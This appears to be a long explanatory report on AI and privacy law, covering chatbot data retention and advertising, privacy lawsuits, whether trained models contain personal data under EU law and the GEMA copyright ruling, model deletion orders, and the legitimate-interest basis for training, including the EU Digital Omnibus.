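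That matters because people regard these conversations as private. In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than rated email or social media posts that way. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot.

### Safety checks and court orders

Companies also keep chats to detect abuse. OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT's temporary chats or show them in the user's history, but it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In 2025, Google kept Gemini's temporary chats for three days. The products are similar, so OpenAI may not need the full 30 days.

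OpenAI has proposed a way to check for abuse without being able to read every conversation. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company said it was developing automated checks and encryption that would make conversations effectively inaccessible even to OpenAI. Only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. If this works, chatbot companies don't need routine access to readable chats for safety, and to that extent such access is an implementation failure.

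Zero-retention agreements are weaker evidence for the same point. The customers are businesses that OpenAI can identify and cut off, while anyone can open a free account under a false name. A company that keeps nothing would also have trouble noticing if someone planned an attack over several weeks in conversations that each looked harmless.

Companies also keep data because the law requires them to, though they sometimes resist. In 2025, the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, obtained a court order that made the company preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted and temporary ones. VentureBeat describes users' anger at learning that OpenAI had not been deleting their chats. The order stopped applying to new chats on September 26, 2025, but a month later OpenAI was still storing some chats from April to September.

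The Times, which had originally asked for 1.4 billion conversations, then demanded a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles.

The preservation order did not cover Enterprise customers. Nor did it affect businesses with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. Those businesses had more protection than a consumer who had pressed "delete". A company can therefore limit what a court could demand from it by deciding in advance to store less data.

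### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August had extended them to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appear in the free version and in Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI says they help pay for the computing these versions need and don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

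OpenAI chooses advertisements partly by the topic of the current conversation. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats and the memory feature. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Whittaker's 2024 prediction that the expense of AI would push companies to sell personal information has come partly true, because OpenAI uses conversations to select the advertising it sells, although it does not sell the conversations themselves.

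OpenAI promises not to place advertisements near conversations about health, but it does not explicitly promise to keep ChatGPT's memory of an illness from affecting the advertisement beside a later question about travel. As with Google's use of Mastercard's data, using Ines's cancer to choose that advertisement would violate contextual integrity even if the advertiser learned nothing, because she mentioned it to get medical advice.

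Using old chats to personalize advertisements is a profitable violation. Users can turn off personalization and still get the same answers, with advertisements based on the current conversation. OpenAI did not at first offer personalized advertisements in most of Europe. Free users can also avoid advertisements if they accept fewer messages and give up features such as image generation. These limits show that advertising revenue pays for something users want, but not that OpenAI needs their old conversations to earn it.

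Protecting children from advertising also requires some inference about users. To avoid showing ads to minors, OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals that include the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT.

### What users allege in court

Several US lawsuits now test whether people have agreed to all this. None of the claims below has been proved.

A ChatGPT user says in a federal lawsuit in Southern California that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google through tracking code on its site. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that she had consented to terms that expressly let it disclose information about her use, including her prompts, to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

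That argument seems to conflict with what OpenAI tells users elsewhere. On a help page about how it advertises its own products, OpenAI says it gives marketing partners data such as IP addresses and scrambled email addresses, but not conversations. Both statements can be true, because a defendant may argue that disclosure would have been lawful without admitting that it happened, and the third parties in the terms may include suppliers who help run the service. But a user who read only the help page would not expect her prompts to reach Meta.

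Two other ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action after the reports about human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarizes their claim that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. OpenAI may again argue that the users consented. But King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to find out what it did with chats, so it seems unlikely that many users knew.

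Consent is an even weaker defense where children are concerned. On October 13, 2026, a parent in Hawaii sued OpenAI on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law and that OpenAI built profiles of the children and trained on their data, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). They also allege that a child can open an account just by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". The plaintiffs want a stake in the company, as in the Clearview settlement. OpenAI had not yet responded when the suit was reported.

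Stricter age checks would keep more young children out, but companies would have to collect identity documents or facial scans from adults too. It would be simpler to stop training on the chats of anyone who appears to be under 18, which Microsoft said it already did for signed-in users in 2025.

AI notetakers raise a different problem because they record everyone on a call. A 2025 suit accuses one, Otter.ai, of recording people who had never agreed to its terms. Consent from the person who switched on the notetaker cannot settle that complaint. A judge dismissed a separate suit about Google's Gemini but allowed the plaintiffs to file an amended complaint.

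### What 321 incidents show

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2024), Lee, Yang and colleagues looked at a much wider range of AI products. They began with 1,049 entries in a public database of AI controversies, 364 of which had a privacy label. They discarded 54 of those 364 because AI was not involved or nobody's privacy was at risk. Then they checked a random tenth of the unlabeled entries and found 11 more privacy cases, for a total of 321 between 2012 and 2023.

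For each incident, two researchers decided which of three descriptions applied:

- AI created the risk, because its abilities or requirements made the violation possible. Fake pornographic images of real people are an example.
- AI worsened a risk that already existed, by making it larger, more frequent or more intense.
- AI did not meaningfully change the risk.

AI created or worsened the risk in 298 cases (92.8%). Surveillance was the most common type of risk, with 150 cases. AI never created surveillance but usually made it worse, for example by giving organizations a reason to collect more data.

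The percentage depends partly on Lee and colleagues' decision to exclude incidents in which AI played no part, such as ordinary data leaks. The two researchers agreed closely when they independently labeled the type of risk in 65 cases. But they decided together whether AI had created or worsened each risk, so we don't know how often they would have agreed separately.

A risk that AI creates may still be avoidable. In one of the cases, Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot trained on real text conversations, revealed people's names and home addresses. AI made this leak possible, but the developer could have removed the addresses before training without making the chatbot worse at conversation. The 92.8% figure is evidence that AI companies need specific privacy measures, not that such measures would fail.

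The same research group interviewed 35 people who build AI products. According to *Privacy in the Age of AI*, the interviewees were not very aware of the privacy risks specific to AI, and had more reasons to neglect privacy work than to do it. Legal requirements were a major reason to do it, but also led them to aim for the legal minimum. This suggests that at least some of the 298 violations were implementation failures.

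### Eight cases, sorted by grade

Several chatbot leaks had simple causes. The Decoder recalls that in March 2023 a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline. In 2025, a researcher found nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. Users had ticked a box that let search engines find the conversations, but many may not have understood what it meant. OpenAI called the feature a "short-lived experiment" and removed it, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Removing the feature could not delete every copy, and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes shared conversations that anyone could read on the Internet Archive.

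Meta's AI app had a similar problem in 2025, when people posted medical and legal questions to its public feed, apparently without realizing that strangers could see them. The violation was accidental, but it was also partly profitable for Meta, which wanted people to fill the feed.

Lee and colleagues also describe an artist who found photographs from her medical treatment in LAION, a public collection of images that developers have used to train image generators. She suspected that someone had stolen them from her late doctor's files and put them online, where a scraper picked them up. Deleting her photographs would cost almost nothing, but finding every such photograph among billions of images would be expensive.

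| Case | Main cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT titles shown to other users | Software bug | Accidental |
| Shared ChatGPT chats in Google | Confusing sharing option | Accidental |
| Meta AI's public feed | Confusing sharing option | Accidental, partly profitable |
| Lee Luda's leaks | Private details left in training data | Accidental |
| Medical photographs in LAION | Scraping without individual checks | Costly |
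| Contractors reading ChatGPT chats | Need for realistic examples | Costly, partly profitable |
| Preserved ChatGPT logs | Court order | None of the four |
| Clearview AI's face database | Product identifies strangers | Necessary |

Half of these cases are mainly accidental, and only Clearview's violation is necessary to the product. But a different choice of cases could easily change that balance. Accidents attract attention because someone sees a stranger's chat on a screen. Users see nothing comparable when a company trains on their chats by default, so the practice seldom appears in incident databases. If we replaced the March 2023 bug and Lee Luda with default training and personalized advertising, the list would include as many profitable violations as accidental ones.

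Counting people instead of incidents would change the result more. The sharing option exposed about 100,000 conversations, while OpenAI's training default applies to most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But a stranger reading one conversation about an illness may harm its author more than training a model on it would, if the model retains nothing specific.

The result also depends on how far back we trace the cause. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* attributes another accident to a faulty prompt box that sent whatever people typed to Google as a search. Their prompts then appeared in Google's Search Console, a tool that shows website owners what people searched for. OpenAI could fix the fault without giving up web search. But any chatbot that searches the web has to send something to a search engine, and if Ines asks about a rare symptom, even a short, well-chosen query may reveal why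 she is asking.

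## Does a trained model contain personal data?

Suppose a model has memorized Ines's forum post. Whether she has a right to have the post deleted from the model depends on whether the law treats the model as containing personal data or only as a tool that sometimes produces it.

If the model contains Ines's personal data, a company that merely stores the model is processing that data and needs a legal basis, even if nobody ever extracts the post. Ines could ask what data the model contains about her and demand that the company correct or erase it. This would support critics who call privacy violations structural, because engineers cannot easily remove one person's data from a model's parameters. If the model contains no personal data, she has rights only over what goes into the chatbot and what comes out. The company could then comply by filtering answers, which would support the view that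 violations are failures of implementation.

### Hamburg's answer: fragments of words

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argues in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models never store personal data. A model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training it learns that "Mü" is often followed by "ller", and in other contexts by "he", which makes "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the authority's view, these relationships describe the German language and not a woman called Mia Müller. The EU Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers, IP addresses and exam answers as personal data, but these all point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

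Researchers have nevertheless extracted personal details from models. HmbBfDI replies that some matches may be coincidences, and that EU case law counts only lawful means of identification that do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise and may be illegal in Germany. One research team reported spending only $200 on an attack, but the authority objects that this covered the queries, not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

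The argument about tokens would also imply that a text file listing Ines's phone number contains no personal data, because the file consists of numbers that stand for single characters, and none of those characters refers to her. If a model reliably completes her phone number, and nothing in the prompt gives the digits away, its parameters must somehow distinguish her number from others. HmbBfDI rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but a stranger could get Ines's number from such a model without restoring the rest of the data.

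The authority also says that models typically reproduce training data only under targeted attack. That claim was doubtful even in 2024 for facts about public figures. The law firm VISCHER (2024) points out that a chatbot can name the head of the Swiss data protection authority when asked who holds the post. Ahmed and colleagues later got two of four commercial models to reproduce long passages of a book without bypassing any safeguards. Ines could also recognize her own address without consulting nine terabytes of text.

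HmbBfDI's position is better supported for most private people, because models seldom reproduce their contact details without a strong clue. But this is an empirical finding that could differ for another model or person. Other regulators are divided. Denmark's regulator compares a model to a statistical report, which contains no personal data even if it was based on some. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, holds that numbers which encode data may identify people, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

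### The European Data Protection Board's answer: it depends

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB to settle the matter, and the board replied in December 2024 with the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It holds that some models always contain personal data because their purpose is to provide them, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Regulators should treat such a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

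- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant", considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A regulator should look at the cost of an attack, the technology available and who has access to the model. A model might therefore pass when only a company's employees can use it, but fail once anyone can download it.

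The developer has to supply the evidence, such as records of how it filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy and which attacks it tested. The EDPB warns that passing a test only shows resistance to the attacks in that test. If the regulator finds the developer's documents unconvincing, the developer may have broken the law for that reason alone.

This fits the technical facts much better than a general yes or no, since memorization varies with the data and the training method. But the standard is very strict, because the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". Suppose a model's training data include 100 million people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure. The expected number of people exposed is

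100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100.

The average risk looks tiny, but the model probably exposes about 100 people, and the developer may not know which ones. Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in their medical models.

Under a literal reading of the test, almost no general-purpose chatbot's model would be anonymous either, because these models can answer questions about politicians and actors. Ines couldn't tell from that result whether the model contains her own post. It would be more useful for her to know whether anyone could realistically get information about her out of the model.

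The two answers also have different consequences for companies.

| Question | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Does storing a model count as processing personal data? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Do people's rights extend to the model itself? | No, only to inputs and outputs | In principle, unless the model is anonymous |
| Can unlawful training make later use unlawful? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |

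The EDPB expects a company that uses someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk, but the company cannot ignore a regulator's or court's finding against the developer. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, however, the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of its later use. So a developer could break the law during training, accept a fine and keep a valuable model. Developers therefore have a reason to prevent memorization but little reason to ask permission before training.

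KC and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that memorization by itself needs a legal justification, but that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain or moves into a new setting. On this view, a model that has memorized Ines's post would be a legal problem from the start, and a much more serious one if an insurer could extract the post.

### Personal data for one holder but not another

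In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice made the question depend more explicitly on who holds the data. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected the comments and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte without the writers' names. The press release CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarizes three conclusions:

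1. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it.
2. Data with the names replaced may be personal for an organization that can identify the people, but not for one that cannot.
3. The agency's duty to inform the writers depended on what the agency itself could do when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case was not about AI, but its reasoning suggests that the same parameters could be personal data for a model's developer and not for some of its users. The developer has the training data, so it can look up the start of Ines's post and test whether the model completes it. A hospital that runs a copy of the model to summarize letters may have no realistic way to identify her from it. An insurer that already knows part of her story might be able to get the rest from the model.

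If so, Ines's rights would apply mainly against the developer, who is also best able to act on them. The third conclusion supports this, since a developer that scraped her post under her name could not escape its duties by showing that its customers can't identify her. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) calls the judgment good news for AI training, but also notes that an organization that collects personal data and passes it on in coded form is still bound by the law.

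The analogy is imperfect because the agency could link each comment to its writer, while no developer has a list that links parameters to people. But the first conclusion is still a problem for Hamburg's argument that the contents of a model do not "relate" to anyone. Ines's account of her fear of a relapse relates to her, and splitting it into tokens does not obviously change that if the model can put it back together.

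In 2024, California amended its consumer privacy act to state that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. This is close to the EDPB's approach, although the act excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves, so it might not cover a public forum post. The amendment also does not explain how a company should delete information from a model.

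### Song lyrics inside ChatGPT

A German copyright case has tested the claim that models store nothing. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained copies of them. The judgment, published in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), reasons as follows:

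1. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics.
2. When someone asked ChatGPT for the words of a song, its answer clearly contained them.
3. The lyrics are too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorized them.
4. EU copyright law covers copies in any form, so it does not matter that these consist of probabilities.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how easily users can provoke ChatGPT, it set the chatbot a riddle of 13 questions, such as "6 times 6", whose answers together made up lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because GEMA had got its answers without such steering.

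OpenAI also argued that nobody could identify a set of data inside the model that represented a song. The judges answered that an MP3 file counts as a copy even though it discards part of the recording, and that some image files spread the information about a picture throughout the file. They saw no need to decide exactly how memorization works.

The ruling is not final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending before Munich's higher regional court, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expect memorization to be the central issue. In July 2026 the court that issued the ruling reached the same conclusion about Suno, the maker of a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts a British ruling on the image generator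 Stable Diffusion. The British court found that the model's parameters do not store the protected works, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains. The EU Court of Justice may clarify the law. In March 2026 it heard a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, which partly concerns the training of Gemini, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*.

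If the Munich reasoning survives, it seriously weakens the argument about tokens, because song lyrics also enter a model as fragments of words. But it carries over to privacy only in part:

- **Evidence.** A correct email address is weaker evidence of memorization than a whole song, because it may be a good guess.
- **Effort.** The court said a copy can exist even if someone needs full access to the parameters to make it visible. Data protection law considers only the means people are reasonably likely to use.
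- **Content.** Copyright protects a writer's particular words. Data protection law also covers the fact that Ines had cancer, however the model phrases it, and the EDPB includes inaccurate information that a model infers.

The court also dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. This was the part of the suit closest to privacy, so the ruling offers little direct help to people when a chatbot makes false statements about them.

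OpenAI's defense contains some of the best support for the view that the problem is structural. The company told the court that it could not reverse the training, that current research offered no way to unlearn a specific text, and that an order against the models could force it to stop operating in Germany. But a defendant has good reason to exaggerate how hard an order would be to obey, and OpenAI also said that it adjusts its models after training to keep them from reproducing such texts.

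### Orders to delete a whole model

US regulators have a remedy that does not depend on what a model contains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models along with the data behind them:

- **Everalbum** (2021) ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.
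- **WW**, formerly Weight Watchers (2022), and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without their parents' permission. They had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million.
- **Rite Aid** (2023), a pharmacy chain, used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and could not use the technology for surveillance for five years.

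Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". On this reasoning, the company should not profit from data it had no right to use, whether or not anyone could extract a face from the model.

The EDPB says European regulators may also order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data, the whole training set or the model itself. But the order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would be enough. Deleting Everalbum's models removed one product from a company that had misled the people in its photos. If the developer of a general-purpose chatbot had no right to use Ines's post, deleting the model would take the chatbot away from hundreds of millions of people, which a regulator would probably find disproportionate.

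### Erasing or correcting one person

Ines's request would also be hard to carry out, because a model holds no separate record of her. The developer can search its training data for her name and test the model with parts of her post. But finding nothing would not prove that the model contains none of her data, and current unlearning methods tend to hide information without removing it.

A slower solution is to delete the post from the training data immediately and leave it out of the next model, while a filter blocks it in the current one. Large AI companies replace their models often, so honoring many such requests together would add little to the cost of training. The company would also have to find quotations and copies of the post, and make sure the new model didn't get the information from the old one. Erasing the post from models the company controls is therefore mostly a matter of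 time and money, but the company can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

False statements are a different problem because a model can generate one it never stored, so there may be nothing to erase. In 2024, noyb filed a complaint with Austria's regulator because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that OpenAI did not correct the date or answer a request for information about the data it processed. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date only by blocking everything about Schrems.

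A year later, noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story correctly gave his home town and number of children. OpenAI had since enabled ChatGPT to search the web for information about people, and ChatGPT stopped repeating the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. But if the model made up the murders while answering, supplying the facts through search addresses much of the cause.

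People who threatened or brought defamation claims have not fared much better. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery case that he had helped expose. He threatened to sue in 2023 but later dropped the matter. Users then discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name, which protected him but also kept it from discussing anyone else with that name. In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT response stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim.

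In the Holmen and Hood cases, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT said without erasing either man from a model. This is roughly the remedy HmbBfDI recommends. It can work well for false statements if the company checks facts instead of blocking names. A downloaded model may have no such filter or search, so what its parameters contain matters much more.

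## May companies train on personal data without consent?

Removing Ines's data from a trained model is slow and uncertain, so it matters whether a company may train on it. The GDPR lets a company train on personal data if people consent, but a company that copies billions of web pages has no contact with most of the people whose data they contain. SealMetrics, a web analytics company, adds that the developer would have to retrain its model whenever someone withdrew consent. AI companies therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires a test instead of consent.

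### The legitimate-interest test

Suppose Ines marked ten years since her diagnosis with a public Facebook post thanking the hospital, and Meta wants to train a model on it. Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, Meta has to pass three steps:

1. **Interest.** Meta must have a lawful aim. Developing an AI model can count, even if the motive is commercial.
2. **Necessity.** Meta must need the data for that aim. If it could achieve the aim about as well with less personal data, it has to use less.
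3. **Balance.** Even if Meta needs the post, it may not use it if Ines's interests or rights outweigh its own. Children's interests weigh especially heavily.

The necessity step is the legal test of whether a violation is structural. If Meta could leave out the personal data and still get a model that works about as well, using the data is an implementation failure and unlawful. If the model would be much worse without the data, Meta can move on to the balancing step.

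Meta has alternatives to using the posts as they are. It could remove names and contact details, which would hardly affect what the model learns. It could buy text from publishers, but a model would learn little from newspapers about how people write to their friends. Or it could use only posts by people who consent, which would yield less text from a less varied group.

Whether these alternatives are good enough depends on how Meta describes its aim. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, while its plan to train on European posts was on hold, so it can build a capable model without them. But if the aim is a model that understands regional slang and local jokes, the posts are much harder to replace.

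The European Commission listed factors for the balance in a 2025 proposal. The text appears, with the member states' changes, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). A company should consider whether the training benefits the person and society, what the person could reasonably expect given her relationship with the company, and what safeguards the company offers. Safeguards include respecting the technical signals website owners use to refuse AI training, and preventing the model from reproducing its training data.

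Ines has an account with Meta, so Meta can tell her about the training and give her a way to refuse. The company that scraped her patients' forum has no relationship with her. The test could therefore allow Meta to use the Facebook post and forbid the scraper to use the forum post, even though a model would learn from both in the same way.

### The Cologne decision on Meta

Meta announced that from May 27, 2025, it would train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, unless they objected. A German consumer organization, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The organization argued, among other things, that Meta had not demonstrated a legitimate interest, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

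The court refused on May 23. It found that Meta had a legitimate aim, that no less intrusive means would achieve it, and that the balance favored Meta. The court reasoned that training undoubtedly requires large amounts of data, which nobody can anonymize reliably and completely. By then Meta had added safeguards, including a right to object and technical measures to make the data harder to link to a person. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the ruling convincing, says Meta developed these safeguards while working with the Irish regulator.

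The court's finding on necessity comes close to implying that the use of personal data is built into AI training, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If training requires a huge amount of text and nobody can remove all the personal data from it, some will remain in any large dataset. It doesn't follow that Meta needs these particular posts, or that it may keep details it could easily remove.

The ruling also has limited reach. The court issued it in an expedited proceeding after only a preliminary review (Digital Policy Alert, *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*). Loschelder (2025), another law firm, notes that it can't be appealed further, so no higher German court will correct any mistakes in it. A full trial could still reach a different result, and courts in other EU countries don't have to follow the ruling.

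It also concerns a company that used its own users' public posts and told them first. Someone who scrapes the web uses strangers' posts without telling them. Even on Facebook, if Ines had no account and her sister posted about the cancer, Meta would notify the sister but not Ines.

Hamburg's data protection authority also disagreed with Meta. It reportedly opened urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The authority holds that models do not contain personal data, but this is compatible with its objection, which concerned the data used for training. Meta nevertheless started training on schedule. In a later article, Taylor Wessing (2025) recommends the court's published reasons as a reference for any company that wants to train on user or customer data.

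### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The only large fine in Europe over a chatbot's training no longer stands. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. Law professor Theodore Christakis describes the case in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, had not properly informed people how it used their data, had not properly reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante, and had no age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

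The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. When Christakis wrote about the annulment the next day, the court had not yet published its reasons. It may have rejected the findings or only considered the fine too high, and the Garante could still appeal.

Christakis thought the fine might be disproportionate but found the violations hard to dispute. In his account, OpenAI had not identified an adequate legal basis when it launched ChatGPT in Europe. That was an implementation failure, because OpenAI could have worked through the three steps before releasing the same chatbot, though nobody knows whether OpenAI would have passed them.

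### What regulators achieved without fines

In 2023, regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT. By March 2026, none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. One reason may be the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office usually takes the lead. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, and a task force of European regulators noted that authorities should give the new lead regulator, which would be Ireland's, any pending cases about continuing violations. Christakis thinks this may have frozen several national investigations, and contrasts the lack of decisions with the large amount of guidance regulators have written on scraping and training.

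Informal pressure achieved more. When Italy's Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission got Meta to pause its plans to train AI on European users' posts. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, Meta improved its notices and objection forms and added filters to the model's output.

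In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. In April 2025, the commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on such posts.

These cases support the view that many violations are avoidable. OpenAI and Meta added notices, opt-outs and filters, and their products still worked. But when a company settles with a regulator, the legal question stays open, so the next company can make the same argument. X went further and promised to give up the data altogether. Grok still exists, which suggests it did not need the data, though it may be worse at European languages as a result.

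### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may amend the GDPR to answer this question. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It included a new GDPR article, Article 88c, stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, removed the article, then restored a version of it.

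| Date | Text | Treatment of AI training |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | New article allows reliance on legitimate interest |
| April 2026 | Council draft | Article removed |
| May and June 2026 | Council drafts | Explanatory passage states that legitimate interest may apply |
| October 21, 2026 | Council position | New article, now numbered 88bis |

In April, the member states removed the article, although Europe's data protection bodies had supported it on condition that it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The news agency's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was wrong. The decision was not definitive, and companies could have gone on relying on legitimate interest without the article, since removing it would only have kept the law as it was, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted.

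MLex reported that language on legitimate interest had returned by May 21, this time in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany an EU law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding in the same way as its articles.

Cyprus, which chaired the negotiations until the end of June, defended this choice in Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It gave several reasons:

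- Most of the proposed safeguards repeated duties that the GDPR already imposes.
- The GDPR applies to all technologies alike, and an article on AI could create a special regime for one of them.
- Such an article could prejudge how regulators and courts strike the balance in individual cases.
- Singling out one legal basis would suggest that it ranks above the others, when each company is responsible for choosing the right one.

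The member states were due to approve this version in late June. They postponed the vote because Germany and seven other countries wanted more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The article came back under the next chair, Ireland.

Several governments still objected in October. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia wanted the GDPR to remain neutral between technologies. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real data, and then to anonymize it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and an assessment of the law's effects, and it had earlier proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its reasons had little to do with protecting people from AI training.

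### The safeguards in the Council's text

According to Cornelißen, the October text still requires companies relying on legitimate interest to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, because this balancing is part of that legal basis. Companies that use personal data for AI must also adopt safeguards and respect the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR, whatever their legal basis.

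Article 21 makes that right conditional. Ines must give reasons relating to her own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. The Commission's text had listed an unconditional right to object among the safeguards. Either right is hard to use against a scraper because Ines would first have to find out which companies had copied her post.

The GDPR generally bans the use of health data and other sensitive data, but a separate exception allows them in training data if the company did not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

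The June draft gave filtering during collection as an example of a suitable precaution. It also allowed for leaving memorized data in a model if removing them would mean rebuilding the model. But the exception would not apply if the company needed the sensitive data for its purpose, or if users gave the data to the finished system.

The developer of a medical chatbot could find these conditions hard to meet. Patients' accounts of rare symptoms may improve the chatbot, as the theorems on memorization suggest, but the developer loses the exception if it argues that it needs Ines's account. If it says it doesn't need the account, it should have filtered it out. A company that copies an entire patients' forum would also struggle to claim that it collected health data by accident.

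The Council keeps the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But it adds an article on pseudonymized data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it, much as the EU Court of Justice decided in the case of the Spanish bank. A developer who bought such data could train on it without needing a legal basis.

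This may help developers less than they hope. Whether someone can identify a person depends on the means they are reasonably likely to use, and Lermen and colleagues' agents could name many forum users cheaply. A developer with access to such agents would struggle to show that free text about someone's illness and career is anonymous to it. It could more easily show this for a table of coded blood test results.

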